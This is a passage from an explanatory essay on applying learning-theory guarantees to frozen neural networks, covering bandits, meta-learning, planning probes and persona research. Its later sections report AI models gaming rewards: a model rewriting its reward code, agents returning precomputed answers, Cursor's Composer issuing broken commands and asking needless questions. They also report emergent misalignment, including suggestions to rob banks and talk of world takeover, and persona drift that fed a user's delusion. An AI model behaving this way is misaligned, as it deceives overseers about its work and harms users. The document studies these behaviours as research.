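The combined probability is about one in nine million, but it shrinks more slowly for a learner that tries apparently bad arms less often. A gambler who pulled the best arm thousands of times would almost certainly see it pay at least once. The argument needs the 0.3 arm because a regret bound limits pulls of the worst arm only if there is a better arm. The two-armed example therefore illustrates the trade-off but is not an instance of the theorem.

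The best achievable cumulative regret grows like $\ln n$. Setting $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n in the bound shows that a learner with this cumulative regret has a simple regret that falls no faster than a power of $n$. Under equal sampling, simple regret falls exponentially, so with enough pulls equal sampling leads to the better frozen choice.

"Enough" can be a very large number. Bubeck and colleagues say the lower bound should be read as an asymptotic result, one about very long runs. In their simulations with 20 arms, UCB gave better final choices than equal sampling at moderate run lengths, because equal sampling spread its pulls thinly over many bad arms. In the two-armed table, the bound for UCB's most-pulled arm is vastly larger than the bound for equal sampling, but a loss of 0.00000008 is too small to matter to almost anyone.

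Some methods are designed to make a good final choice. Sequential Halving samples all the arms equally, discards the worse half, and repeats until one arm is left. With eight arms and 2,400 pulls, it tries all eight arms 100 times each, the remaining four 200 times each, and the last two 400 times each. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, prove that its worst-case simple regret falls at the best possible rate, $\sqrt{K/n}$ for $K$ arms and $n$ pulls, up to logarithmic factors. They call simple regret an "unverifiable" measure, because the algorithm does not have to certify that the arm it returned is good. Similarly, a regret bound does not certify the network a developer releases, because the bound is an average over possible training runs and the network comes from one of them.

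### Online-to-batch conversion

A general method turns a regret bound for a learner that makes predictions into a guarantee about a frozen rule. Before example $t$, the learner has a hypothesis $h_t$, which for a network is its current weights. It predicts, incurs a loss and updates. Its regret after $T$ examples is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed hypothesis. Many regret bounds hold for every sequence of examples, including those an adversary chooses.

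Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, showed how to convert such results into bounds on the expected loss on new data. Suppose that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and write $L(h)$ for the expected loss of hypothesis $h$ on a new draw from it. Choose one of the learner's hypotheses at random, $h_J$, and freeze it. If the regret is at most $B_T$, then for any fixed hypothesis $h^*$,

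$$\mathbb{E}\, L(h_J) \le L(h^*) + \frac{B_T}{T}.$$

If the learner's regret is at most 100 over 10,000 examples, the expected loss of the frozen hypothesis is at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 above that of the best hypothesis. The random past action in the slot-machine example has the same kind of bound.

The proof relies on the learner forming $h_t$ from only the first $t-1$ examples. Example $t$ is therefore a fresh test of $h_t$, with expected loss $L(h_t)$. This means the average of $L(h_t)$ over all the learner's hypotheses has the same expected value as the learner's average loss during training, which the regret bound limits. *Online Learning* (2019) strengthens the conclusion to hold with high probability in a single run.

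*Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) presents two versions of the conversion. One picks a hypothesis at random, and the other averages the hypotheses. The averaging version, as stated in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019), requires the loss to be convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two parameter settings is never higher than the average of their losses. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. For example, one network might steer a car to the left of a rock and another to the right, but a network with the average of their weights might hit it. The random version is therefore the one that applies to neural networks.

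Neither version covers the last hypothesis, which is the natural one to release. Suppose a gambler with our two arms pulls the worse one every hundredth round and the better one in all other rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the total loss is 100 × 0.2 = 20, so a random past action has an expected loss of 0.002. But the gambler pulls the worse arm in round 10,000, so a developer who froze the last action would lose 0.2 on every pull. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) notes that researchers have more recently worked on high-probability guarantees for the last iterate, meaning the learner's final hypothesis.

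A developer can avoid this problem by testing the last network on fresh examples. This test doesn't require a theorem about the learner, but like the conversion, it relies on later examples coming from the same distribution.

An example shows why the conversion needs independent draws. A learner must predict 10,000 digits, of which the first 5,000 are zeros and the rest are ones. It starts with the rule "always 0" and after each digit adopts the rule that would have predicted it. It makes one mistake, when the ones begin. The best fixed rule makes 5,000 mistakes, so the learner's regret is −4,999. But a rule drawn at random from the learner's history is "always 0" about half the time, and if the ones continue, that rule is wrong every time. The frozen rule's expected error is therefore about 50%, compared with 0.01% for the learner. The learner did well because it switched rules when the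 digits changed, which a frozen rule cannot do.

*Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) extends the method to examples that depend on one another. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because a policy's actions affect what it sees next. If training consists of separate episodes that all start in the same way, we can still freeze the policy from a randomly chosen episode, and its expected shortfall is the total regret divided by the number of episodes. For the guarantee to apply to a released chatbot, users' conversations would also have to be like the ones in training.

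### When the average converges and the player does not

When two learners train against each other, each one's environment keeps changing. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the other player gets the opposite. The equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies games in which both players use a common family of learning methods called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and favours actions with higher totals, while a penalty keeps the player from committing to one too quickly. In continuous time, a player's average regret after time $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t$, whatever the opponent does. For one standard penalty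 and two actions, the constant is $\ln 2$, so the average regret is below 0.001 by time 1,000.

In matching pennies, the players' average frequency of heads converges to one half, but their strategies don't converge. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. With the standard penalty, the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ never changes, where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' probabilities of showing heads. If the matcher starts at 0.9 and the opponent at 0.5, the product stays at 0.0225, and the players repeat the following cycle forever.

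| Matcher's chance of heads | Opponent's chance of heads | Matcher's average payoff if frozen here, against an opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

If we freeze the matcher in the first row, an opponent who notices can show tails every time and win nine rounds out of ten. The matcher's regret bound doesn't prevent this, because it held only while the matcher could respond.

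The random choice that worked for independent examples also fails here. If we draw one strategy from the matcher's history and keep it, the opponent can work out which one we drew. We would have to draw again every round to keep the matcher's overall chance of heads at the average of one half. An average policy can therefore be safe even when most of the policies it averages are not. This problem doesn't arise in games where the only equilibrium has each player always choosing one particular action. Play converges to that equilibrium, and we could freeze the players once they are close enough.

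### What freezing removes

A frozen choice can't respond to changes in the world. Suppose a gambler names the better of our two arms after 10,000 pulls split equally between them, and the arms then swap their payoffs. The $e^{-200}$ was correct for the original payoffs, but the frozen choice now loses 0.2 on every pull, like the frozen mouse that keeps going right after the cheese has moved. A gambler who kept learning could eventually switch, but the bounds in the table assume that the arms never change, so they don't show how quickly.

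Freezing also removes any guarantee that holds only in the limit, such as safe interruptibility. Even a theorem with an explicit rate may not apply if training stops early. The bound for UCB's most-pulled arm applies only after a number of pulls that depends on the gap between the arms. With $\alpha = 2$ and two arms, that number is about 3,200 if the gap is 0.2, but about 527,000 if the gap is 0.02. A developer who stops at 10,000 pulls without knowing the gap can't tell whether the bound applies.

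### Weight updates after release

Language models released in 2026 still mostly keep their weights fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. One obstacle to updating them after release is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what the network had learned. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart warns that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data.

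There are exceptions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on users' interactions with it and can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor announced this in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Cursor also has a model called Tab, which suggests edits as programmers type and is trained on whether they accept or reject them. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Tab reportedly handles over 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 to 33 million arrive in that time.

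Updating of this kind allows the model to be corrected again, but with a delay. If programmers start using a new library, their reactions can influence the next version of the model, although each version's weights stay fixed while people use it. Cumulative regret also matters again, because users now bear the consequences of the model's experiments, as patients do in a medical trial.

It does not restore independent draws from one distribution, because what programmers type next depends on what the model suggested. It also gives little basis for applying a limit theorem, because the software people write keeps changing.

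A regret bound for such a system would also cover only the reward the company measures. According to a daily.dev summary of the Composer announcement, the model learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A system could therefore have low regret by the company's measure while becoming less useful to the people who pay for it.

Frequent retraining may also be unnecessary. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay sets out the optimists' argument that if a model can take in six months of experience on a job as text, it could learn the job without any change to its weights.

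## Whether a frozen network can itself learn or optimise

A network with frozen weights still responds to its input. Gwern Branwen's reply to Turner compares two networks that each play a two-armed slot machine. One has no memory and receives no input, so it can only learn which arm to pull. If the left arm pays during training, it learns to pull left. If the arms swap payoffs after training stops, it keeps pulling left forever because its choice is fixed.

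The other network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it receives the rewards from its earlier pulls as input. The same model-free method trains it, in an environment where the arms sometimes swap. After a swap, it pulls the wrong arm a few times and then switches to the right one, although its weights stay the same.

Bayes' rule shows when it should change. Suppose the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%. A failure is then four times as probable if the arms have swapped as if they haven't. If the odds of a swap are 1 to 99 before the first failure, and we ignore further swaps in between, the odds after $n$ failures in a row are

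$$\frac{1}{99} \times 4^n.$$

They are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should switch after the fourth.

The network does not have to represent probabilities to do this. A counter that goes up with each failure, goes down with each reward and triggers a switch at four would behave in nearly the same way. Gwern similarly points out that engineers could replace the trained network with a one-line rule. His example still shows that a training method with no model of the world can produce a network that responds when the reward moves.

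### Learning to learn as Bayesian inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general explanation of such networks. At the start of each training episode, the program resets the network's memory and draws a hidden task $\theta$ from a distribution $P(\theta)$. The network predicts or acts until the episode ends, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Over many episodes, slow learning in the weights produces fast learning in the memory. This process is called memory-based meta-learning.

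To see why the result resembles Bayesian inference, consider all the training episodes that begin with the same observations. Several tasks could have produced them, and the network cannot tell which one did. The best it can do is to predict the average of what comes next, with each task weighted by its probability given the observations so far:

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

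For example, suppose each episode uses a new coin and every bias is equally common. Among the episodes that begin with three heads and a tail, the next toss is heads in a fraction $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$ of cases. A network that minimises its loss must therefore give heads a probability of $2/3$, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. The formula has the same form as the weighted sum over characters, with tasks in place of characters.

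The mixture assigns any sequence at least $P(\theta^*)$ times the probability that the true task $\theta^*$ assigns it. The predictor's regret, meaning its total log loss minus that of a predictor given the task from the start, is therefore at most $\log (1/P(\theta^*))$. For a task that makes up 1% of the training distribution, the regret is at most 4.6 nats, however long the sequence is. This is a theorem about a learner, and a network with frozen weights can satisfy it. For a task that never came up in training, this argument gives no bound.

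The prior therefore comes from the training distribution, and it may not suit the conditions the network meets after release. Suppose a network was trained on arms that never swap, with every payoff rate equally common. The left arm has paid 50 times in a row, so the network estimates that arm's payoff rate at 51/52. If the left arm then stops paying, the estimate takes 50 more pulls to fall to one half, the estimate for the untried right arm. A network that picks the arm with the higher estimate would need about 50 failures to switch arms, whereas the network trained with swaps needed four.

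Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds the best possible network. The network also needs enough memory, and its accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it generalises. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) repeats the main conditions, which are that the network is expressive enough and training fully converges.

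Meta-learning can happen without developers setting up separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent with finitely many memory states that learns from one endless stream of data. It must return to some memory state repeatedly. Each return works like a reset, and the hidden condition of the world at that moment works like a new task. They warn that developers cannot easily control what an agent learns to learn this way.

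Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks for which they could calculate the optimal behaviour. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the recurrent networks behaved almost indistinguishably from Bayes-optimal agents. Mikulik and colleagues trained the networks for the slot-machine tasks with a policy gradient method, the kind of training that Turner's essay is about.

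Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the optimal agents. An optimal coin predictor needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. After 20 tosses there are over a million possible sequences but only 21 possible counts. The researchers could translate the networks' states into the optimal agents' states and recover nearly the same outputs. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks also kept useless information, such as the order of the tosses. In the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had internal states that resembled the optimal ones, because a random recurrent network tends to preserve its whole input history, so the behavioural results are stronger evidence. These tasks were small, and the researchers expect that in harder ones training may not reach the optimal policy, or the network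 may be unable to represent it.

### Agentic in-context learning

A language-model agent that searches the web or runs code partly determines what it will read next. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) call adaptation in this setting, with fixed weights, "agentic in-context learning" and study it in transformers, the type of network used in most chatbots.

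For any learning algorithm in a broad class that runs for a fixed number of steps, one can prove that some frozen transformer imitates it as closely as we like. If the transformer's action probabilities differ from the algorithm's by at most $\epsilon$ after every possible history, its expected final reward differs by at most $BH\epsilon$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward and $H$ the number of steps. With a maximum reward of 1, six steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.06. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

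In their main experiments, they therefore train transformers on an invented task in which the agent has to identify a hidden target. It can consult tools that return noisy evidence, but each use has a cost that reduces the reward for a correct final answer. The prompt gives the prior probabilities, each tool's reliability and cost, and the remaining budget, all of which vary between episodes. It never includes the reward. Wu and colleagues can calculate the optimal policy exactly and compare it with simpler rules, such as the "knowledge gradient", which values each query as if the agent had to answer immediately afterwards.

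An invented example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the answer is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Two tools are available. Each points to the right answer 65% of the time, and each use reduces the reward by 2%. A single result in favour of B would still leave A more likely, so using one tool cannot change the answer. The knowledge gradient therefore answers A at once, for an expected reward of 0.70. The optimal policy uses one tool and, if it points to B, uses the other. It answers B only if both point to B, and its expected reward is about 0.72.

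Wu and colleagues trained networks with different rewards and tested them on 1,024 histories in which the optimal policy and the knowledge gradient choose different actions. The "outcome reward" depends only on the final answer. The "one-step reward" scores each action only on the immediate progress it makes. A third reward adds intermediate scores to the outcome reward that cancel over an episode and leave the best actions unchanged. For comparison, they trained networks to imitate a softened version of the optimal policy.

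| Training signal | Agreed with the optimal policy | Agreed with the knowledge gradient | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| One-step reward | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Outcome reward with cancelling scores | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Imitation of the softened optimal policy | 93.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The networks trained with the outcome reward and those trained with the one-step reward seem to have encoded similar information about the target. Simple decoders recovered the correct probabilities from their internal states about equally well. But the two groups used this information differently. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of remaining queries from two to four without changing which actions were currently allowed, the outcome-trained networks shifted 19% of their action probability on average, while the one-step networks shifted 2%.

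Another experiment gradually increased how much credit an action received for later progress. With no credit for later progress, the networks agreed with the optimal policy in 7% of the test histories. Agreement rose to 49% when the credit was multiplied by 0.7 for each further step of delay, and to 88% when delay did not reduce the credit. The reward used in training thus largely determined the rule the frozen network followed.

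They then repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model. The prompts described the task in words, with made-up names for the targets and tools, and the model chose each action by replying with a letter. Wu and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move to turn the model's policy into each reference rule. On wordings not seen in training, the outcome-trained version was closer to the optimal policy (0.18) than to the knowledge gradient (0.25), while the version trained with the one-step reward was closer to the knowledge gradient (0.15) than to the optimal policy (0.28). When the researchers attached the tool descriptions to the wrong tools, both versions ended up far from either rule, so the models were evidently using the descriptions.

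The language-model result is less clear than the one for specialised networks. On familiar wordings, the outcome-trained model was 0.13 from the optimal policy and 0.16 from a rule that looks only two queries ahead, so we can't be confident which it followed. Wu and colleagues also caution that their method finds the closest of several candidate rules and does not identify the algorithm inside the network. The model could choose only from a fixed list of actions, and the prompt gave it exact probabilities for every tool, whereas an agent on the open web would have to work out for itself how far to trust a search result.

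### Networks that learn to plan

Adapting to evidence does not require planning, as the counter for the slot machine showed. So researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Their recurrent network learned from 250 million steps of play, without being given a model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts.

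Probes, simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity, predicted for each square of the board whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. They did much better than probes that read only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that was blocked.

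To test whether these plans influenced the network's actions, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a longer one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never take, and nudged it towards the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made alterations of similar size using randomly initialised probes.

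| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, control | Box's route | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the control interventions on the player's route varied widely between random probes, but the real interventions succeeded consistently. The plans decoded from the network became more accurate when it had to stand still for five steps before moving. During training, the network began to solve more levels with this extra time as its internal plans became easier to decode.

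*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Some parts of the network's internal state store the direction in which a box on each square will go. The connections between them encode how each move changes a box's position, and extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Researchers thus found part of a world model inside this network, which the theorem about extracting a world model from a policy did not show to be there.

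An earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Bush and colleagues note that this work does not investigate a wider capacity to plan. Look-ahead is also less surprising in Leela's network, because the network learns from the output of an explicit search program.

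These results make it more plausible that training produces mesa-optimizers, networks that search for actions using an objective of their own. The Sokoban network, however, searches for routes in a highly regular world, and its layers share the board's grid structure. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different kind of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

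### Whether the objective is stable

A network may adapt or plan without having an objective that stays the same in new situations. Experiments so far give different amounts of evidence for adaptation, planning and a stable objective.

| Network | Adapts with fixed weights | Plans | Keeps the same objective in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network on slot machines | Yes | Not needed for the behaviour | Not tested |
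| Sokoban network | Not tested, since it sees the whole board | Yes, on evidence from inside the network | Not tested against rival goals |
| Outcome-trained transformer | Yes | Acts as if it does | Tested only on tasks of the same kind |

We can test the stability of an objective by separating goals that went together in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a platform game level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, but they often missed the coin. The experiment does not show that the agents had the goal of reaching the end, since a strong habit of running right would look much the same.

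A language-model agent might have the score itself as its objective, which would make it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with flattery. In well under 1% of trials, the model went on to rewrite the code that calculated its reward, which it had not practised. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had cheated on its programming tasks. One model was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that. In August 2026, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during an evaluation, and judged that they seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer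 worked.

These cases show that language-model agents sometimes pursue a score at the expense of the task, but not how reliably they do so or whether they would in unfamiliar settings. As long as its tricks work, an agent that has learned only a few ways to raise its score, such as looking for the answer key, will behave like one that pursues high scores in general. To tell them apart, researchers could announce an unfamiliar scoring rule that conflicts with what the user plainly wants. An agent that pursues high scores in general would exploit the rule at once, whereas one that knows only a few tricks would first have to learn a new trick. The rule has to conflict with the user's wishes because otherwise an obedient assistant would follow it too.

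Wu and colleagues' networks closely matched their training rewards, but this does not show that the networks pursued reward. The networks were never given the rewards, and could have learned which actions to prefer without representing reward.

### Which theorems about learners apply again

The clearest case is the bound on a Bayesian predictor's log loss, which applies to a frozen network that predicts nearly Bayes-optimally, as long as the true task was reasonably common in training. Similarly, a network that acts nearly Bayes-optimally has low average regret over tasks like those it trained on. But many regret bounds for learners hold for every task in a family. The Bayesian result does not guarantee this, because poor performance on a rare task has little effect on the average that training optimises.

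Kosoy's learnability condition is harder to satisfy, because it requires the loss from not knowing the environment to approach zero as the agent becomes more patient and so gives weight to ever longer periods. A frozen network has limited memory and was trained on episodes of limited length. It might do well over periods of that length, but this would not show that its loss approaches zero as the periods grow.

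The recurrent network that plays the slot machine is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, even after its weights are frozen. If an experimenter swaps the arms, the network changes its behaviour in response to the rewards, unlike the network with no memory.

Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models needs a policy oracle, an agent that responds well to descriptions of changes. Gwern notes that if the input identified the arm that currently gives rewards, a suitably trained network could switch arms without a single failure. Wu and colleagues' transformers also responded to altered tool reliabilities in the prompt, though with some error. Both resemble a policy oracle only slightly, because the theorem requires good responses to a much larger set of changes.

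The theorem about safe interruptibility is harder to apply to a frozen network. Wu and colleagues trained a frozen transformer to imitate Q-learning from a transcript, so a frozen network can approximate a safely interruptible algorithm. The transformer's average error in action probabilities was 0.016 on transcripts like those in training, and 0.067 on transcripts of 32 steps, twice the longest it had trained on. However, the theorem holds only in the long run. We would also need to know which algorithm a network is running, since one that updated like Sarsa could learn from its transcript to avoid interruption.

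Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument also requires a learner that receives rewards. A frozen agent that can read its test results partly meets this condition, but the argument's other assumptions would still have to hold. If tampering with the score never came up in training, we cannot use the theory of meta-learning to predict what the network would do when it first had the chance.

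## Whether the character accounts for the system's goal-directed behaviour

Suppose someone proves that an agent with certain values never interferes with the people who oversee it, and a chatbot's Assistant character has those values. The proof predicts the chatbot's behaviour only if nearly all of the chatbot's goal-directed behaviour comes from that character. If the network also has goals of its own, or often switches to other characters, the chatbot may still interfere. The agents that pursued high test scores don't settle whether the condition holds, because that behaviour could come from the character or from the network that simulates it.

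Researchers have mainly approached the question by training a model on something narrow and seeing what else changes, and by altering a network's internal activity while it runs.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *The persona selection model*, models trained this way have expressed desires to harm people or take over the world.

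Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and showed that training on bad advice also produces it. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any field made the model broadly malicious, but correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

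The character account predicts this, because someone who deliberately gives dangerous advice about brakes is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways.

Wang and colleagues found that o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, also became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for inaccurate answers. They ran this experiment because the answers used for fine-tuning came from a language model instructed to be wrong, and the fine-tuned model might simply have absorbed those instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model received only scores from a grader and had no examples to copy. The original o3-mini often mentioned in its reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT, while the retrained models sometimes mentioned another persona, such as a "bad boy".

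Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code also nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5% on the same test. Since health advice has little to do with programming, this suggests that both kinds of retraining changed the model's character. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the original training had also produced a narrow habit that changing the character did not remove.

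### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues looked for the common cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many components called features. Each feature is active on only a small share of text, so researchers can often guess what it represents. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most during the harmful training. They then "steered" the model with each one, adding it to the network's activity to see how the answers changed.

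In ordinary text, the most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model did not misbehave on the test until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

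However, the misaligned models played more than one character between them. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm and satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Each training set led to its own mixture of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. A theorem about "the misaligned character" would therefore be hard to apply, since it isn't clear which character that is.

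*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. A defender of the character account can reply that only the question-and-answer pairs are evidence about the Assistant, because they show the Assistant itself replying like a villain. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the model-written phrasing may have mattered more than the question-and-answer format.

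Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) studied "persona vectors", directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The persona selection model* reports that adding one of these directions to the activity produces the trait. Instructions, examples in the conversation and training data also change the activity along these directions. This suggests that training can shift a model's character much as a prompt does, which supports treating both as changes to the weights $p_w(z \mid h)$ on the characters.

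### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, the network should represent it alongside the others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including editor and ghost, and averaged its internal activity over its answers in each role. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

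The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were at one end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end, but it was far from the extremes of the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activity and the average over all the fully played roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the main one.

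They also tested whether the axis affects behaviour. Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the persona. In Qwen and Llama, Lu and colleagues then prevented the activity from moving too far from the Assistant's end. If $h$ is the activity at some layer, $v$ the axis (with length 1) and $\tau$ the lowest value allowed, the rule is

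$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

For example, if $\tau$ is 5 and the activity measures 3 along the axis, the rule adds 2 units of $v$, but if the activity measures 6, the rule does nothing. The rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. Much of the harm therefore depended on the activity leaving the Assistant's region, but just over 40% of the harmful answers remained, even though the prompts were of a kind that should favour a character-based defence.

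The models also left that region without any attack. Conversations about coding kept them close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature drew them away. In one simulated conversation that Anthropic describes, Qwen moved from cautious answers to encouraging a user's delusion of awakening the AI's consciousness. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis well, but predicted the change from the model's previous position poorly. A theorem about the Assistant's conduct over a long conversation therefore needs assumptions about both the user and the Assistant.

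The evidence from base models is less direct than it sounds. Lu and colleagues fed text written by the post-trained Gemma to its base model and found nearly identical main directions in both models. They also used the axis from post-trained models to steer the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B. When the steered base models completed sentences such as "My job is to", they described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the axis already had a related meaning before post-training, though its association with being an AI seems to have come later. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar continuity for emotion, which researchers could detect equally well in the activity of base and post-trained models.

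### Preferences that change with the character

An internal direction for a character is not by itself evidence about goals. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to such evidence in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by studying choices. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model chose to do, and scored how much it favoured each task. They then found a direction in each network's activity that predicted the scores of tasks not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

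In Gemma, this direction also controlled the choice. Adding it to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other could move the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

They then told the models to play other characters, including an evil one. Under the default Assistant, harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 units lower than harmless ones along the direction in Gemma. Under the evil character, they scored 1.15 units higher. The direction weakly predicted the evil character's choices, with a correlation of 0.24. Assuming that the evil character wanted what the Assistant wanted would have given a correlation of −0.15.

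The network seems to reuse part of one mechanism for valuing options across characters, and the character it is playing determines which options the mechanism rates highly. The network's preferences reverse when the character changes, which is a reason to apply theorems that assume stable preferences to one character at a time.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common tendency in the model's choices that persisted whatever character it played, as one might expect if a single agent were behind all the characters. They found no clear sign of such a tendency. This is evidence against the shoggoth view, on which the network has goals of its own, but the experiment covered only choices between everyday tasks. Those choices might not reveal a hidden goal that affected behaviour only in rare, high-stakes situations.

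### The coin-flip test

Some results are harder to fit with a neutral simulator. *The persona selection model* describes a test in which a user tells the model that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means a simple calculation with dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

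The models are predicting the user's words, which the Assistant's preferences should not affect. The coin is fair, so a neutral predictor should give each outcome about the same probability. Across 50 variants of the test, the base model usually did so, while the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude preferred.

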